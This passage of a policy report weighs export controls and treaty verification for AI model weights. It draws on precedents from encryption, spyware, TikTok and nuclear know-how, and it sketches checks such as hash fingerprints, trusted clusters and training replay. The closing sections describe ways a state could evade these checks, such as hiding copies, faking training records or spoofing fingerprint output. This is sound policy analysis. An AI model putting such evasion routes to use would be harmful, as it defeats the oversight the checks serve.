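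Encryption controls are only a limited guide to controls on closed weights. A competent programmer could write a strong encryption program from published mathematics, so the foreign supply was almost unlimited, but nobody can produce the weights of a leading model from published papers without paying for the training. Encryption is much more like an algorithmic advance, which one person can understand and reproduce. If the same pattern held, putting training methods on a control list would burden the companies that sell AI while foreign researchers worked out the methods themselves.

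### Code as speech in American courts

The encryption controls also led to two rulings on whether the US Constitution protects computer code. Daniel Bernstein, then a graduate student at the University of California, Berkeley, had written an encryption program called Snuffle. The State Department told him he needed a licence to publish it, and in 1995 he sued.

In May 1999 a panel of the federal appeals court for the Ninth Circuit ruled 2–1 for Bernstein. The majority reasoned that programmers use source code, the form of a program that people write and read, to explain ideas to each other. It held that the licensing system was an unconstitutional prior restraint because it let officials delay or block that speech without firm time limits or adequate review by a judge. The full court then agreed to rehear the case and withdrew the opinion, so it isn't binding precedent. The government relaxed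 its rules in January 2000, before the full court ruled.

Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs on his website for a course on computers and the law. Officials told him he could export a chapter of his textbook on paper without a licence, but would need one to export it electronically if it contained working encryption code. In April 2000 the Sixth Circuit held in *Junger v. Daley* that the First Amendment protects source code because it is an expressive way to exchange ideas about programming. The court added that code also makes a computer do something, so the government may regulate it if the rule serves a substantial interest and restricts speech no more than necessary. The judges sent the case back to the lower court without striking down the rules.

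Neither court considered anything like model weights. The Ninth Circuit panel limited its ruling to source code and left open the status of object code, the form that machines run. Weights are closer to object code because people can't read them, so a control on transferring them would probably be easier to defend than the licence requirement in Bernstein. Restrictions on papers about training methods would be harder to defend, because a paper is only speech and can't be run.

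### Hacking tools and the people who fix them

In December 2013, after reports that Western companies had sold spying tools to repressive governments, Wassenaar's members added controls related to intrusion software, which they defined as software that evades a device's defences and either extracts or alters data or makes the device run outside instructions. They listed the systems and software used to create, deliver or command intrusion software, and the technology for developing it. They did not list intrusion software itself, perhaps because almost everyone with an infected phone would then have held a controlled item.

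In a 2015 analysis, the digital-rights group Access Now found the definition broader than most others in the computer category, which often rely on measurable performance. But after reading sales brochures and technical documents, the group concluded that the control covered only a narrow set of products marketed for intelligence work.

Security researchers expected much wider effects from the version that BIS proposed in May 2015. It would have required a licence for every destination except Canada, with a presumption of denial for products that exploit flaws unknown to the manufacturer. A researcher in Boston who found a flaw in a Korean phone might have needed a licence to send its maker a working demonstration. Google said it might have to apply for thousands, perhaps tens of thousands, of licences. BIS withdrew the proposal that summer to revise it, and in 2016 the US government went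 back to Wassenaar to renegotiate the entry.

The members failed to agree that year, but in December 2017 they narrowed the text. The technology entries no longer apply to vulnerability disclosure (reporting a flaw to those who can fix it) or cyber incident response (sharing information needed to deal with an attack). Software that only delivers updates with the owner's permission is also exempt. The United States applied its version in March 2022, more than eight years after the listing, although EU companies had been subject to the original entry since the end of 2014.

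The listing gave governments some power over spyware sellers. In 2016 Italy revoked the general export licence of Hacking Team, a Milan company that sold spyware to police and intelligence agencies. German prosecutors investigated the spyware maker FinFisher for exporting without a licence, and the company became insolvent in 2022. But governments can also license harmful sales. Israel, which applies the Wassenaar lists without being a member, licensed exports of NSO Group's Pegasus spyware, which some customers used against journalists and activists. Licensing also had little effect on criminal groups that write their own tools, because they had no reason to apply.

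Advanced AI models complicate the entry further. The list covers software "specially designed or modified" to generate intrusion software. A general-purpose model that can write such software on request was probably not specially designed for it, but a copy that someone has trained further on exploits might count as modified. A model's unpublished explanation of how to build a new exploit could also arguably be controlled under the entry for technology. Developers would then need to know which of their models' many daily answers were controlled exports. In the 2015 dispute, people who do defensive security work objected only after the text was finished, which suggests that drafters should consult them before listing such an ability.

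### A temporary control on one use of neural networks

BIS has already used the temporary category that Mayer Brown suggested for dangerous models. In January 2020 it used the category to control software specially designed to train a type of neural network to analyse geospatial images, such as satellite photographs. Exporters needed a licence for every destination except Canada.

The entry was very narrow. It covered only software with a graphical interface in which a user could pick out examples of an object, such as a vehicle or a house. The software also had to adjust those examples for scale, colour and rotation, train the network on them, and then find the object in other images by matching patterns of rotation. Software that lacked any of these functions was not covered. Published software was also exempt, which mattered because programmers already used free tools to train image networks.

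Entries in this category lapse after a year unless BIS extends them, which its rules allow only if the United States has proposed a control to one of the international regimes. BIS extended this one in January 2021 and January 2022, and the normal three-year limit ran out in January 2023. The Wassenaar list of December 2022 has no such entry among its controls on computer software, and BIS does not appear to have created a permanent entry of its own.

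There is no good public evidence that the control kept this ability from anyone, though a refused or abandoned sale leaves little trace outside the company's files. BIS wrote an entry precise enough for an exporter to apply, but that precision made it easy to design around. Anyone listing AI methods would face the same trade-off.

### China's catalogue and the sale of companies

China keeps a catalogue of technologies that companies may not export or may export only with a licence. On 28 August 2020 Beijing added "personalised information push service technology based on data analysis" to the technologies that need a licence. This category covers recommendation algorithms, such as the one that chooses the next video on TikTok. Earlier that month President Trump had ordered TikTok's Chinese owner, ByteDance, to sell the app's American business.

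ByteDance said it would comply with the catalogue, so a buyer could no longer be sure of getting the algorithm with the app. No sale followed in 2020, though American courts had also blocked parts of Trump's orders. When Washington renewed the pressure in 2023, China's Commerce Ministry said a sale would involve exporting technology and need its approval. The deal that closed in January 2026 gave American and other investors control of a new company for US users. ByteDance kept just under 20 per cent of the new company and licensed the algorithm to it instead of selling it.

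The catalogue probably strengthened ByteDance's position, and Beijing's, in those negotiations. It worked because the deal had a named seller and a single asset that the buyers wanted, and both governments were watching. It did not keep the general idea in China, since YouTube and Instagram had built rival short-video feeds with their own recommendation systems before the deal closed.

Meta's purchase of Manus is a less direct test. Manus, which makes an AI agent that carries out tasks for users, began in China and moved its headquarters to Singapore in 2025. At the end of that year, Meta agreed to buy it. In January 2026 China's Commerce Ministry said it would examine whether the deal complied with the rules on technology exports, export controls and overseas investment. In April China's planning agency reportedly ordered the companies to undo the purchase, using its power to review foreign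 investment. If so, the catalogue helped to open the case but the order rested on another law, and moving the headquarters did not put Manus's technology beyond Beijing's reach.

The October 2026 draft would add the weights of large models to the catalogue. Chinese officials know from TikTok how useful a listing can be when a foreign buyer appears, and may value the new entries partly for that reason. A treaty list would have much less of this appeal, because other states would have a say in what it covered.

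### Consensus with Russia at the table

Wassenaar decisions have become harder to reach since Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022. A European Commission white paper of January 2024 cited reports that Russia had blocked controls on emerging technologies, according to the National Law Review's *EU export control list update* (2026). *US, allies explore Russia's exclusion from Wassenaar export control regime* (2024), in the trade journal WorldECR, described discussions of a "Wassenaar minus one" that would exclude Russia.

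The arrangement still works in part. At the plenary of December 2025, the members updated entries on lasers, cameras and seabed surveying equipment, and removed underwater vision systems and some temperature sensors because they no longer had military significance. Changes agreed through the international regimes by April 2026 raised the general control threshold for one type of industrial laser from 1 to 2 kilowatts, and the threshold for rechargeable battery cells from 350 to 500 watt-hours per kilogram. Rivals can apparently still agree to relax old controls, but new controls on technologies over which they compete are now made outside the arrangement.

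The EU has bypassed the veto in Wassenaar. In May 2025 its member states committed to controlling items outside Wassenaar's decisions, and the Commission put these in a separate "500 series" of entries. *EU moves to consolidate export control powers after Russia blocks multilateral agreements* (WorldECR, 2025) reports that the entries cover quantum technology, advanced chips and chipmaking equipment. The states made further commitments on 15 April 2026, and the enlarged list took effect on 20 November that year. The National Law Review notes that this update kept quantum computers on the EU list but removed them from the computer category's general control on technology. Some controls on technology for quantum components remain.

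The Australia Group, which doesn't include Russia, recently tightened its control on machines that make DNA and RNA, lowering the threshold from chains of 1,500 bases to 500. This suggests that Russia's veto may be the main obstacle in the group where it has one, but that group controls different goods, so the comparison is suggestive at most.

No public record shows that any member has proposed adding AI model weights to the Wassenaar list, but members negotiate in private, so a failed proposal could have gone unreported. The nearest known case is the geospatial software. The chair's 2025 statement mentions no change concerning AI, and the EU's additions cover chips and other hardware, along with related software and technology, but not model weights. Even the older computer entries in the 2022 list fit AI badly, because they rate a machine by its speed on 64-bit numbers. Many AI chips work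 mostly on shorter numbers, and a chip that works only on those scores zero.

A proposal to list weights would also have to meet Wassenaar's criteria for choosing items. Members consider whether buyers could get the item outside the participating states, whether governments could control its export effectively, and whether they could specify it clearly and objectively. Published weights fail the first criterion. Closed weights do better, but Chinese developers train strong models of their own and China isn't a member, so a listing would constrain American and French developers while the Chinese government decided what controls to place on its own. An algorithmic advance would be hard to fit to any of the three criteria once more than one company understood it.

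### Large firms and determined actors

These controls work best on organisations that plan to stay in business. A company such as Google or Alibaba has export lawyers, keeps records and can lose its licences or face large fines. Netscape shipped a weaker browser abroad and ByteDance changed what it was willing to sell, although neither had any security reason to do so. The few companies that hold the most capable closed models are all of this kind, so an export control on weights would reach almost everyone with such weights to transfer, which encryption controls never did.

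But these companies already guard their best weights for commercial reasons, so the control changes their behaviour only when they want to transfer weights in a way that a government considers dangerous, such as placing them in a cheap but poorly guarded data centre or selling a private copy to a foreign ministry. It would have a much larger effect on companies that publish their models if the list covered publication, which the Wassenaar exemptions currently exclude.

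The threat of prison may deter some employees from stealing technical information, but prosecution can't undo a theft. Export law mostly adds one more charge against thieves and disloyal insiders, and prosecutors often have others available. In March 2024, for example, the US Justice Department charged Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, with stealing trade secrets about the company's AI chips and data-centre software.

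Controls on intangible items can also harm the people they are meant to protect. Rules on intrusion software threatened to slow the repair of security flaws, and encryption weakened to meet export rules left ordinary users exposed for years. A control on model weights could do the same if it kept foreign hospitals or banks from running a capable model on their own machines to find flaws in their software, while a hostile state used a stolen copy. Exempting defensive users from the start would reduce that harm, but exporters would have to judge which customers are genuine defenders, and a state intelligence service can easily set up a company that looks like one.

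## What nuclear controls on knowledge show

The controls on encryption and spyware tried to hold back products that many good programmers could write. Governments have tried harder and longer to control nuclear knowledge, and the United States and the Soviet Union cooperated on this even during the Cold War. Much of the knowledge leaked anyway, yet few states have built a bomb. One reason is that a bomb also needs fissile material (highly enriched uranium or plutonium), which is very hard to make and can be weighed by inspectors. How far the nuclear record applies to AI depends on whether AI also needs an ingredient that is hard to make and that inspectors can measure.

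### Know-how attached to equipment

The Nuclear Suppliers Group is 48 governments that coordinate their licensing of nuclear exports. Seven governments, including the United States and the Soviet Union, founded it in London in 1975, a year after India exploded a nuclear device using technology it had received for peaceful purposes. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear material around the world, publishes the group's guidelines. The group's description of itself, in the IAEA's *Communication Received from the Permanent Mission of the Argentine Republic* (2026), shows that it is as loosely organised as the Wassenaar Arrangement. Its guidelines are voluntary, its members decide by consensus, and each government does its own licensing.

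The group has two lists. The Trigger List of 1978 covers reactors, enrichment plants and other equipment made specially for handling or producing fissile material. Exporting an item on it "triggers" a requirement for IAEA inspections in the receiving country. The Dual-Use List of 1992 covers goods that also have ordinary industrial uses.

Neither list includes ideas, but under the Nuclear Suppliers Group's *Guidelines for Nuclear Transfers* (2023), technology directly associated with a Trigger List item should receive as much scrutiny as the item itself, as far as national law allows. The same applies to software specially made for developing, producing or using the item. A company that needs a licence to sell a reactor pump therefore also needs one to send an engineer abroad to teach a customer how to build the pump. Published information and basic research are exempt, as they are under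 Wassenaar.

The guidelines go further for enrichment. Suppliers of plants that use established enrichment methods should avoid, as far as practicable, transferring design and manufacturing know-how, and should provide the plants under conditions that do not let the buyer replicate them. Developers of closed-weight models already sell access on similar terms, and more securely, because customers can use a model without ever receiving its weights.

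The guidelines also cover plants built with knowledge gained from an exported one. If a German firm supplies an enrichment plant to Brazil, and Brazilian engineers want to use what they learned to build a similar one for Argentina, Brazil should first get Germany's consent. This is because the new plant would be "of the same type", which the guidelines define as using the same or similar physical or chemical processes. A treaty on weights could borrow this rule for models that developers distil or fine-tune from a listed one. The rule is easier to apply to enrichment plants, since there are few of them and their physical process is usually obvious.

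The Nuclear Suppliers Group has mostly tightened its rules after they failed. In the early 1990s its members learned that a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty (unnamed in the document, but evidently Iraq) had bought unlisted industrial goods and used them to build listed ones. In response, the group created the Dual-Use List. In 2004 it added a catch-all rule, which tells governments to control even unlisted items if the buyer may want them for a nuclear weapons programme. Such a rule works when a buyer's harmful purpose sets it apart from other buyers. It would help little with training methods, because almost everyone who wants a better method wants it to train a better model.

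There is no public measure of how many transfers of know-how these rules have stopped. The group says almost all refusals have concerned countries with nuclear programmes outside IAEA inspection, but it doesn't separate refused drawings from refused equipment. Officials were still discussing intangible transfers, among other difficulties, at the OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency in 2026.

### Secret from the moment of conception

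American law on nuclear weapons data controls ideas directly. Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, information about the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons is "born secret", no matter who thinks of it. In *‘Born Classified’*, the press lawyer James Goodale (1979) pointed out that the government had to show only that the information met the Act's definition and that the publisher had the knowledge the Act requires, not that anyone had classified, leaked or taken the information. In principle, a physicist who works out a weapon principle on her own is barred from publishing it.

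The government tested the doctrine in 1979 against *The Progressive*, a small monthly magazine. Howard Morland, a journalist without access to classified material, had written an article for its April issue about how a hydrogen bomb works. Judge Robert Warren blocked publication on 26 March. His decision in *United States v. Progressive, Inc* (1979) described a clash between national security and the constitutional rule against prior restraint. According to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *United States v. Progressive, Inc*, he saw "no plausible reason" why the public needed the technical details for an informed debate, and feared that wrongly allowing publication could lead to "thermonuclear annihilation for us all".

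The magazine appealed, but before the court ruled, newspapers published similar information and the government dropped the case. The article came out in the November issue, according to EBSCO. No higher court has decided whether the doctrine is constitutional.

The injunction therefore bound one magazine for about six months but did nothing to stop people outside the case, and the lawsuit drew attention to the article by implying that it was broadly right. A rule that made powerful training methods secret from birth would face this problem more often. Few people were trying to publish on hydrogen bombs in 1979, whereas thousands of researchers now publish on how to train AI models, and different groups often find the same improvement within months of each other.

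### How much the open literature was enough for

By then the government had evidence that secrecy could not hold back weapon design for long. In spring 1964 the Livermore weapons laboratory in California began the Nth Country Experiment, which asked a few young physicists with no access to weapons secrets to design a nuclear weapon from open sources. According to the National Security Archive, a research institute that publishes declassified documents, the experiment's conclusion was that a government with limited resources could develop a "credible" weapon.

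The evidence is limited, in part because nobody built the device. Robert Selden and David Dobson, the two physicists who finished the work, were confident that their design would have worked. Their confidence rested partly on how officials with clearance reacted to their briefings, according to the Nuclear Museum. Two experts wrote a critique, but the government has released it with so many deletions that outsiders can't tell how serious their doubts were.

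The Energy Department released part of the summary report in 1995 but withheld the bibliography, which the National Security Archive says listed unclassified publications. Anyone could read those works in a library, but the bibliography showed which ones to read. A treaty body that kept a list of dangerous AI papers would need to keep the list secret for the same reason.

For AI, the experiment's most important limitation is that the physicists had to produce only a design, not plutonium or enriched uranium. A government that repeated their success would still have needed reactors or enrichment plants, which take years to build and are much harder to hide than documents.

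### The drawings that Khan sold

A. Q. Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, worked in the Netherlands in the 1970s for a supplier to the European enrichment consortium Urenco. He stole centrifuge designs and took them back to Pakistan, where they became the basis of its uranium enrichment. His network later sold designs and parts to Iran, Libya and North Korea.

The customers' progress varied a great deal:

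| Country | When it had the designs | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Pakistan | Mid-1970s | Weapons-grade uranium by about the mid-1980s; nuclear tests in May 1998 |
| Iran | 1987 | Announced in April 2006 that it had enriched uranium to the level for power reactors |
| Libya | From the late 1990s | Gave up its programme in December 2003 without a working enrichment plant |

Stolen drawings clearly helped Pakistan by letting it skip years of research. Even so, close to a decade passed between the theft and the production of material for a bomb, and Iran took 19 years to reach a much lower level of enrichment. The drawings didn't supply special metals, precise parts or engineers experienced with fragile machines. Politics also slowed Iran, which suspended enrichment for part of the period while it negotiated with European governments. The delays therefore can't be credited to any one control,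 and certainly not to secrecy, which had already failed in all three cases.

### Destroying a file in Switzerland

The Tinners, a Swiss family of engineers, were part of the same network. In 2004, Swiss authorities collected files from Friedrich Tinner and his sons Urs and Marco as evidence for a criminal case. Crail reports in *Swiss Destroy Key A.Q. Khan Evidence* that the files included digital copies of an advanced nuclear weapon design believed to be Pakistani. According to Dawn, President Pascal Couchepin said the files also held detailed plans for centrifuges and missiles.

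In November 2007 the government had the files destroyed while the IAEA watched. DW reported that the government wanted to keep them from terrorists and from states with no right to them. But Crail notes that the network may already have shared the weapon design among its members, or with customers such as Iran and North Korea.

In December 2008 the Swiss authorities disclosed that the federal prosecutor's office held more documents from the case, which Swissinfo described as copies of the files destroyed a year earlier. The state had controlled the evidence, wanted to destroy every copy and invited international observers, but it still missed a set in one of its own offices. A government trying to delete a stolen AI model could miss copies in the same way.

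Switzerland also thought it had a legal reason to act. According to Swissinfo, a country without nuclear weapons isn't entitled under the Non-Proliferation Treaty to possess documents about making them. On that reading, the treaty already includes something like a ban on possessing information. The case shows that enforcing such a ban can conflict with a criminal prosecution. According to *Affaire Tinner*, a report by the Swiss Parliament's oversight delegation, the government knew that destroying the evidence would probably halt the prosecution. When an investigating judge later asked the federal police to help him get copies, their director told them to refuse. Swissinfo's *Cabinet slammed in nuclear secrets case* reports that the delegation found the government's reasons unconvincing and its briefings to members of parliament inadequate.

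A Swiss court convicted the three Tinners in 2012. In a case of stolen weights, investigators could avoid part of the conflict between preserving evidence and destroying dangerous information. They could delete the weights and keep the file's digital fingerprint, which would prove which file the thief held.

### Declaring research that uses no uranium

International rules have occasionally applied to research itself. The most widely accepted example is the Additional Protocol, which the IAEA's board approved in 1997. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors had found a secret Iraqi weapons programme that their checks on declared material had missed. The protocol gives inspectors more information and access. States join voluntarily but are then legally bound. According to the IAEA, 136 states had a protocol in force at the start of 2021.

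Article 2 of the IAEA's model text requires a state to give a general description, and the location, of research on the nuclear fuel cycle that involves no nuclear material. The duty covers research anywhere in the world that the state funds, specifically authorises or controls, or that others do on its behalf. A declaration form from Myanmar's atomic energy department, DAE Myanmar (2018), lists the subjects:

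- conversion of nuclear material;
- enrichment;
- fuel fabrication;
- reactors;
- critical facilities, which are small assemblies for studying chain reactions;
- reprocessing of used fuel;
- processing of certain kinds of radioactive waste.

Suppose a state-funded university spins empty centrifuge rotors to study vibration. The laboratory has no uranium, so ordinary nuclear accounting would miss it. Under the protocol, the government has to declare the laboratory's address and say that it works on enrichment, but doesn't have to hand over rotor designs or results. If the declaration seems wrong or incomplete, the IAEA can ask to visit.

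Most lists of algorithmic advances are unworkable because an entry precise enough to enforce would teach the forbidden method. The Additional Protocol avoids this problem by naming broad fields and requiring states to report who is working on them and where. An AI treaty could similarly require states to report the location and general subject of large research projects on training efficiency, but not their findings. These reports would reveal which teams exist, and a state might not want its rivals to know that, but they wouldn't give away a method.

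The protocol would be a weaker model for AI than it looks, because its main duty covers work that governments fund, authorise or control. For private research, a state has only to make every reasonable effort to report certain sensitive kinds, such as enrichment. Most advanced AI research takes place in private companies, so an AI version would have to rely on the original's weakest part.

It also requires least of the states that already have nuclear weapons. The UK's version covers only research done for or with a state without nuclear weapons, or otherwise relevant to one. An AI treaty that followed this pattern would exempt much of the work in the United States and China, where the leading developers are.

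The subjects on the list are all steps in making or handling nuclear material, and weapon design isn't among them. The protocol treats research as a clue to where material may later appear, so it depends on a second system that counts the material. It also excludes theoretical and basic research, which in AI would be a large exemption because a small experiment can improve every later training run.

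### A ban on a kind of computer program

The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran went further and banned some research outright. Iran agreed with China, France, Germany, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States to limit its nuclear programme in return for relief from sanctions. Section T of the agreement's first annex barred Iran from activities that could contribute to developing a nuclear explosive device. According to the Institute for Science and International Security's *Iran's Likely Violations of Section T*, the section's first item prohibited "designing, developing, acquiring, or using computer models to simulate nuclear explosive devices".

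The remaining items concerned specialised explosives and test equipment. For some of these, the agreement let Iran seek approval for a non-nuclear use under monitoring, but it made no such exception for simulations. The ban on simulations is probably the closest a modern arms agreement has come to listing software that a state may not have, even within its own borders.

Section T didn't specify who would check any of this. In September 2017 the IAEA's director general, Yukiya Amano, asked the parties for clarification, Murphy (2017) reported for Reuters in *IAEA Chief Calls for Clarity on Disputed Section of Iran Nuclear Deal*. "Our tools are limited," Amano said, in the text VietNamNet carried as *IAEA chief calls for clarity on disputed section of Iran nuclear deal*. Russia argued that the agency had no authority over Section T because the section didn't mention the agency. Russia's deputy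 foreign minister, Sergei Ryabkov, said the issues were outside the agency's competence, according to Iran News Daily's *IAEA Has No Authority over JCPOA’s Section T*. The agency and the Western parties disagreed with Russia.

Defenders of the agreement thought the inspectors had enough power. The Carnegie Endowment (2017) argued that the IAEA could use the Additional Protocol and then, if questions remained, Section Q of the agreement, which let it request access to sites, including military and undeclared ones, to check for activities inconsistent with the deal. If Iran refused, a dispute process could end in the return of sanctions. Brookings' *Preventing Iranian nuclear weapons work* conceded that the criticism had some merit but called it exaggerated, partly because the threat of sanctions gave Iran a reason to let inspectors in.

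David Albright, a former weapons inspector who heads the Institute for Science and International Security, disagreed. He told The Tower that verification would be incomplete if Russia blocked instructions to check Section T and the agency found no way round it. His institute later argued that computer modelling is easy to disguise with cover stories that outsiders struggle to assess, and alleged that Iran had probably broken the ban after 2016.

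The defenders had the better legal argument, but permission to enter any building helps only if inspectors know which one to enter. A simulation can run on an ordinary computer and leave nothing visible from outside, so inspectors would need a tip, a leaked document or a defector to know where to ask for access. Even then, they would have to distinguish a weapons program from other physics software. Work on specialised explosives at least involves a workshop and some equipment. An AI treaty that prohibited a training method would resemble the simulation ban. Its drafters would need to settle who checks compliance and what evidence justifies a visit. Section T left the parties to argue over both questions.

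Nobody resolved that argument, because the agreement collapsed. The United States left in May 2018, and Iran began to exceed the limits in 2019. In February 2021 Iran stopped applying the Additional Protocol, the first of the tools Carnegie had relied on. In September 2025 Britain, France and Germany brought back the earlier UN sanctions. Iran, Russia and China disputed their right to do so, and in October Iran declared the agreement over.

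By late 2026, International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspectors had lost access to some Iranian enrichment sites, which are far easier to find than a computer program. Iran had not let them into the sites that the United States and Israel bombed in June 2025, according to The Jerusalem Post's *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*. In September 2026 the IAEA referred Iran to the UN Security Council for the first time in 20 years. Kossaify (2026), in *UN sanctions committee paralyzed as nuclear watchdog refers Iran to Security Council*, described the committee responsible for sanctions as paralysed. Naharnet's *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* reports that Iran told the agency in November that talks about monitoring could not proceed while it was under threat of attack.

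Even so, the agency still has a figure for the material that worries it most, which JNS's *Iran says IAEA can’t resume inspections until US military threat removed* gives as 972 pounds (about 441 kilograms) of uranium enriched to up to 60 per cent. Inspectors arrived at such figures by measuring material while they had access. No one can give a comparable figure for Iran's computer models or weapon drawings, and no one could have when the agreement was working.

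### What plays the part of uranium in AI

Controls on nuclear knowledge seem to have delayed the spread of nuclear weapons, though it is hard to say by how much, because few governments that could have built a bomb tried to, and those that did also faced sanctions, sabotage and shortages of equipment. The Nth Country Experiment suggests that secrecy about weapon design added little delay for a determined state. Secrecy about how to make fissile material probably mattered more, since a country without Khan's drawings would have had to do the research itself. In both cases the knowledge was useless without a scarce material, which gave the other controls time to work.

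Those who think AI has an equivalent chokepoint cite advanced chips, which few companies make and governments can count. On this view, a leaked training recipe is like a centrifuge drawing. To train a 10²⁶-operation model in 90 days, its holder still needs to obtain some 13,000 chips, get them through licensing, and find the electricity to run them. Duties to keep recipes secret are then worth having even if some recipes leak.

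The opposing argument is that using a trained model requires nothing comparable to uranium. Hendrycks and colleagues class weights with weapon designs, but a design still has to be built, whereas a copied trillion-parameter model needs only one server to run. Its holder also doesn't need the building experience that Khan's customers lacked, because that experience is already incorporated in the file.

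Chips also differ from uranium in how much of them a task requires. Better engineering can reduce the material in a bomb, but only within limits that physics sets. If the computing needed for a given ability keeps falling threefold a year, the 13,000 chips fall in three years to:

13,000 ÷ 3³ ≈ 480 chips

That is fewer than the roughly 760 chips at which the US rule of November 2026 starts to require a licence. Uranium also has few uses outside reactors and weapons, but companies buy the same chips by the million for ordinary business, so a few hundred in the wrong hands would be hard to notice.

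The two answers mostly concern different items:

| What leaks | What the recipient still needs | Could a count of that input reveal the project? |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapon drawings | Fissile material | Often, while inspectors have access |
| Recipe for a 10²⁶-operation model | About 13,000 chips for 90 days | Very probably, for now |
| A more efficient training method | Fewer chips than before | Less and less as methods improve |
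| Weights, for use by a small group | One server with eight chips | Almost certainly not |

The nuclear record gives some support to protecting algorithmic advances through secrecy duties combined with controls on chips. It gives much less support to relying on either measure once a model's weights have leaked. A leading model's weights are more like finished fissile material than a design drawing, because the expensive work is already done. That is a reason to guard them at the source as strictly as governments guard plutonium.

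## Could declared weights and research be checked?

Inspectors can check plutonium stocks by weighing them, and a promise to guard model weights as carefully would reassure a rival only if inspectors could check it too. Suppose China declares four Tier 1 models under the illustrative entry and names the three data centres that hold them. American inspectors might want to confirm that a file in one of those data centres is the declared model, that the data centres run only declared models, and that nobody in China keeps an undeclared copy elsewhere.

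Confirming what a declared file is, or what a data centre runs, is a technical problem that inspectors could solve with good enough instruments, because they know which file or building to examine. To rule out a hidden copy, they would have to show that none exists anywhere. A one-terabyte drive fits in a drawer, so however many places inspectors searched, a copy could still be somewhere they hadn't looked.

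Baker and colleagues, most of them at RAND, examined the technical side of verification in a 2025 working paper that had not yet gone through formal peer review. A state could cheat by misreporting what a declared data centre did, by openly declaring forbidden work and hoping that nobody noticed, by using a declared data centre for undeclared work, or by hiding a data centre. It would choose whichever route inspectors watched least well, so excellent checks on three routes would not make up for a poor check on the fourth. Baker and colleagues chose to account for computing rather than stored data, partly because data take up so little space, so their methods are mainly meant to detect hidden computing, not hidden files.

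### A fingerprint lodged with the treaty body

The easiest check is a cryptographic fingerprint, a short number calculated from a file of any size. The common method SHA-256 produces a 64-character fingerprint even for a terabyte of weights. Changing a single weight gives a completely different fingerprint, and nobody knows a practical way to make another file with the same fingerprint or to recover a file from its fingerprint.

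A state would lodge a fingerprint of the weights file when it declared the model. Inspectors would later recalculate the fingerprint from the file in the data centre. At a gigabyte a second, this would take about 17 minutes for a one-terabyte file. If the fingerprints match, the file is identical to the one the state declared. The inspectors would learn almost nothing about the weights, though they could tell if the file was an exact copy of a published model by comparing the two fingerprints.

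A matching fingerprint doesn't show that the file is as capable as the state claimed or that customers are using it. A state could register the fingerprint of a weak model and keep a stronger one secret. Inspectors would have to run the capability tests on the fingerprinted file itself and separately find out whether the data centre uses it.

Fingerprints also change for innocent reasons, such as compressing the model, training it further or splitting the weights among chips differently. The treaty could prescribe a standard file layout so that splitting the weights doesn't change the fingerprint, but a developer that updates its model every week would still have to submit 52 fingerprints a year.

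The software is ordinary and free, so this check is ready now. Its weak point is the computer that runs it, because a state could program its own server to display the right 64 characters no matter what file the server held.

### A room inside a room

Baker and colleagues suggest solving that problem with a small "trusted cluster" that both sides help secure. The inspectors supply and operate the computers in an inner room. The host state controls the outer room, where it blocks radio signals, searches people as they leave and limits how much information goes out. The host can then bring in its weights, data and code, and the inspectors ideally leave with only a pass-or-fail result.

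Inspectors would still have trouble with a model written for chips they don't trust. American inspectors could ask a Chinese developer to convert its code to run on American chips, or they could imitate the Chinese chip in software. One expert told Baker and colleagues that imitation would cost about 10,000 times as much, so it would be practical only for very small tests.

Another option is to use security features built into the AI chips. With Confidential Computing, a chip runs only a program that both sides have approved, hides the data from everyone else and signs the result. The UK's AI Security Institute has used early versions in a pilot with Anthropic and OpenMined, a non-profit, to run confidential safety tests. But a government would attack these features much harder than a criminal would, and their record is poor. Intel reported 55 flaws found in its own and AMD's versions in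 2024 alone. If today's chips proved too weak, replacing four million of Nvidia's H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* likewise expected simple versions of these tools soon but doubted that existing chips would resist a well-resourced state. It called computing infrastructure that both sides trust "a tall order". Building two nested rooms requires no new physics, however, and governments could start with one before they had a treaty.

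### Re-running part of the training

A fingerprint identifies a file but doesn't show how the developer made it. Inspectors need the training history if the treaty counts training operations, or if they suspect that a developer distilled its model from a listed one. Developers already keep some of the records that would show this history. During a long training run, they regularly save copies of the unfinished weights so that they can recover from a crash. A treaty could require them to keep those copies, along with the code, the training data, and the order in which they used the data.

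Inspectors would pick a stretch of the training run at random, load the weights saved at its start and repeat the training in the trusted cluster. If they get roughly the weights saved at its end, the developer's account of that stretch is probably true. They would then do the same for other stretches.

Suppose the run has 1,000 stretches and the developer has invented the records for 50 of them. If inspectors repeat 60, the chance that they miss every false one is about:

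0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 0.05

They would therefore catch the developer 95 times out of 100. If it had invented only 10 stretches, they would catch it about 45 times out of 100. Repeating 60 stretches of a 10²⁶-operation run takes 6 × 10²⁴ operations, or about 70 days on 1,000 H200 chips at full speed. Dividing the run into 10,000 stretches would cut that to a week, but the developer would have to store 10,000 copies of a one-terabyte file.

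The repeated training never matches perfectly, because chips round numbers and may add them in a different order each time. Inspectors have to accept small differences, and a dishonest developer can try to keep its cheating within that tolerance. Baker and colleagues warn that a state might be able to fake records of training it never did, and they list tests for detecting such fakes among the unsolved research problems. This check would also expose more than any other, because it uses the developer's data, code and recipe. No state would allow it outside a trusted cluster, so it can't be ready before the cluster is.

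### Checking answers against the declared weights

Inspectors can check whether a model already serving customers is the declared one. The data centre records a random sample of questions and answers, and the inspectors run the declared weights on the same questions. If the answers match, the declared model probably produced the recorded ones. A language model's output depends partly on chance, so the data centre also has to record the random numbers it used.

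This takes much less computation than repeating training. The service described earlier, with ten million customers, generates about 10¹¹ tokens a day. A sample of one token in 10,000 is 10 million tokens, which a single eight-chip server can generate in under three hours.

Some answers will differ from the re-computation even if the data centre is honest, for the same reasons that repeated training runs differ, so inspectors would have to look at how often they differ. If, for illustration, an honest data centre's tokens disagreed with the re-computation once in 1,000 and a secretly retrained model's disagreed once in 50, inspectors would expect about 10 mismatches from the honest data centre and 200 from the retrained model in a sample of 10,000 tokens. A lightly compressed copy of the declared model would be much harder to tell apart from the original, but it would also matter less because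 it is nearly the same model.

The inspectors would handle customers' private questions, which is another reason to do the work inside the trusted cluster and delete the sample afterwards.

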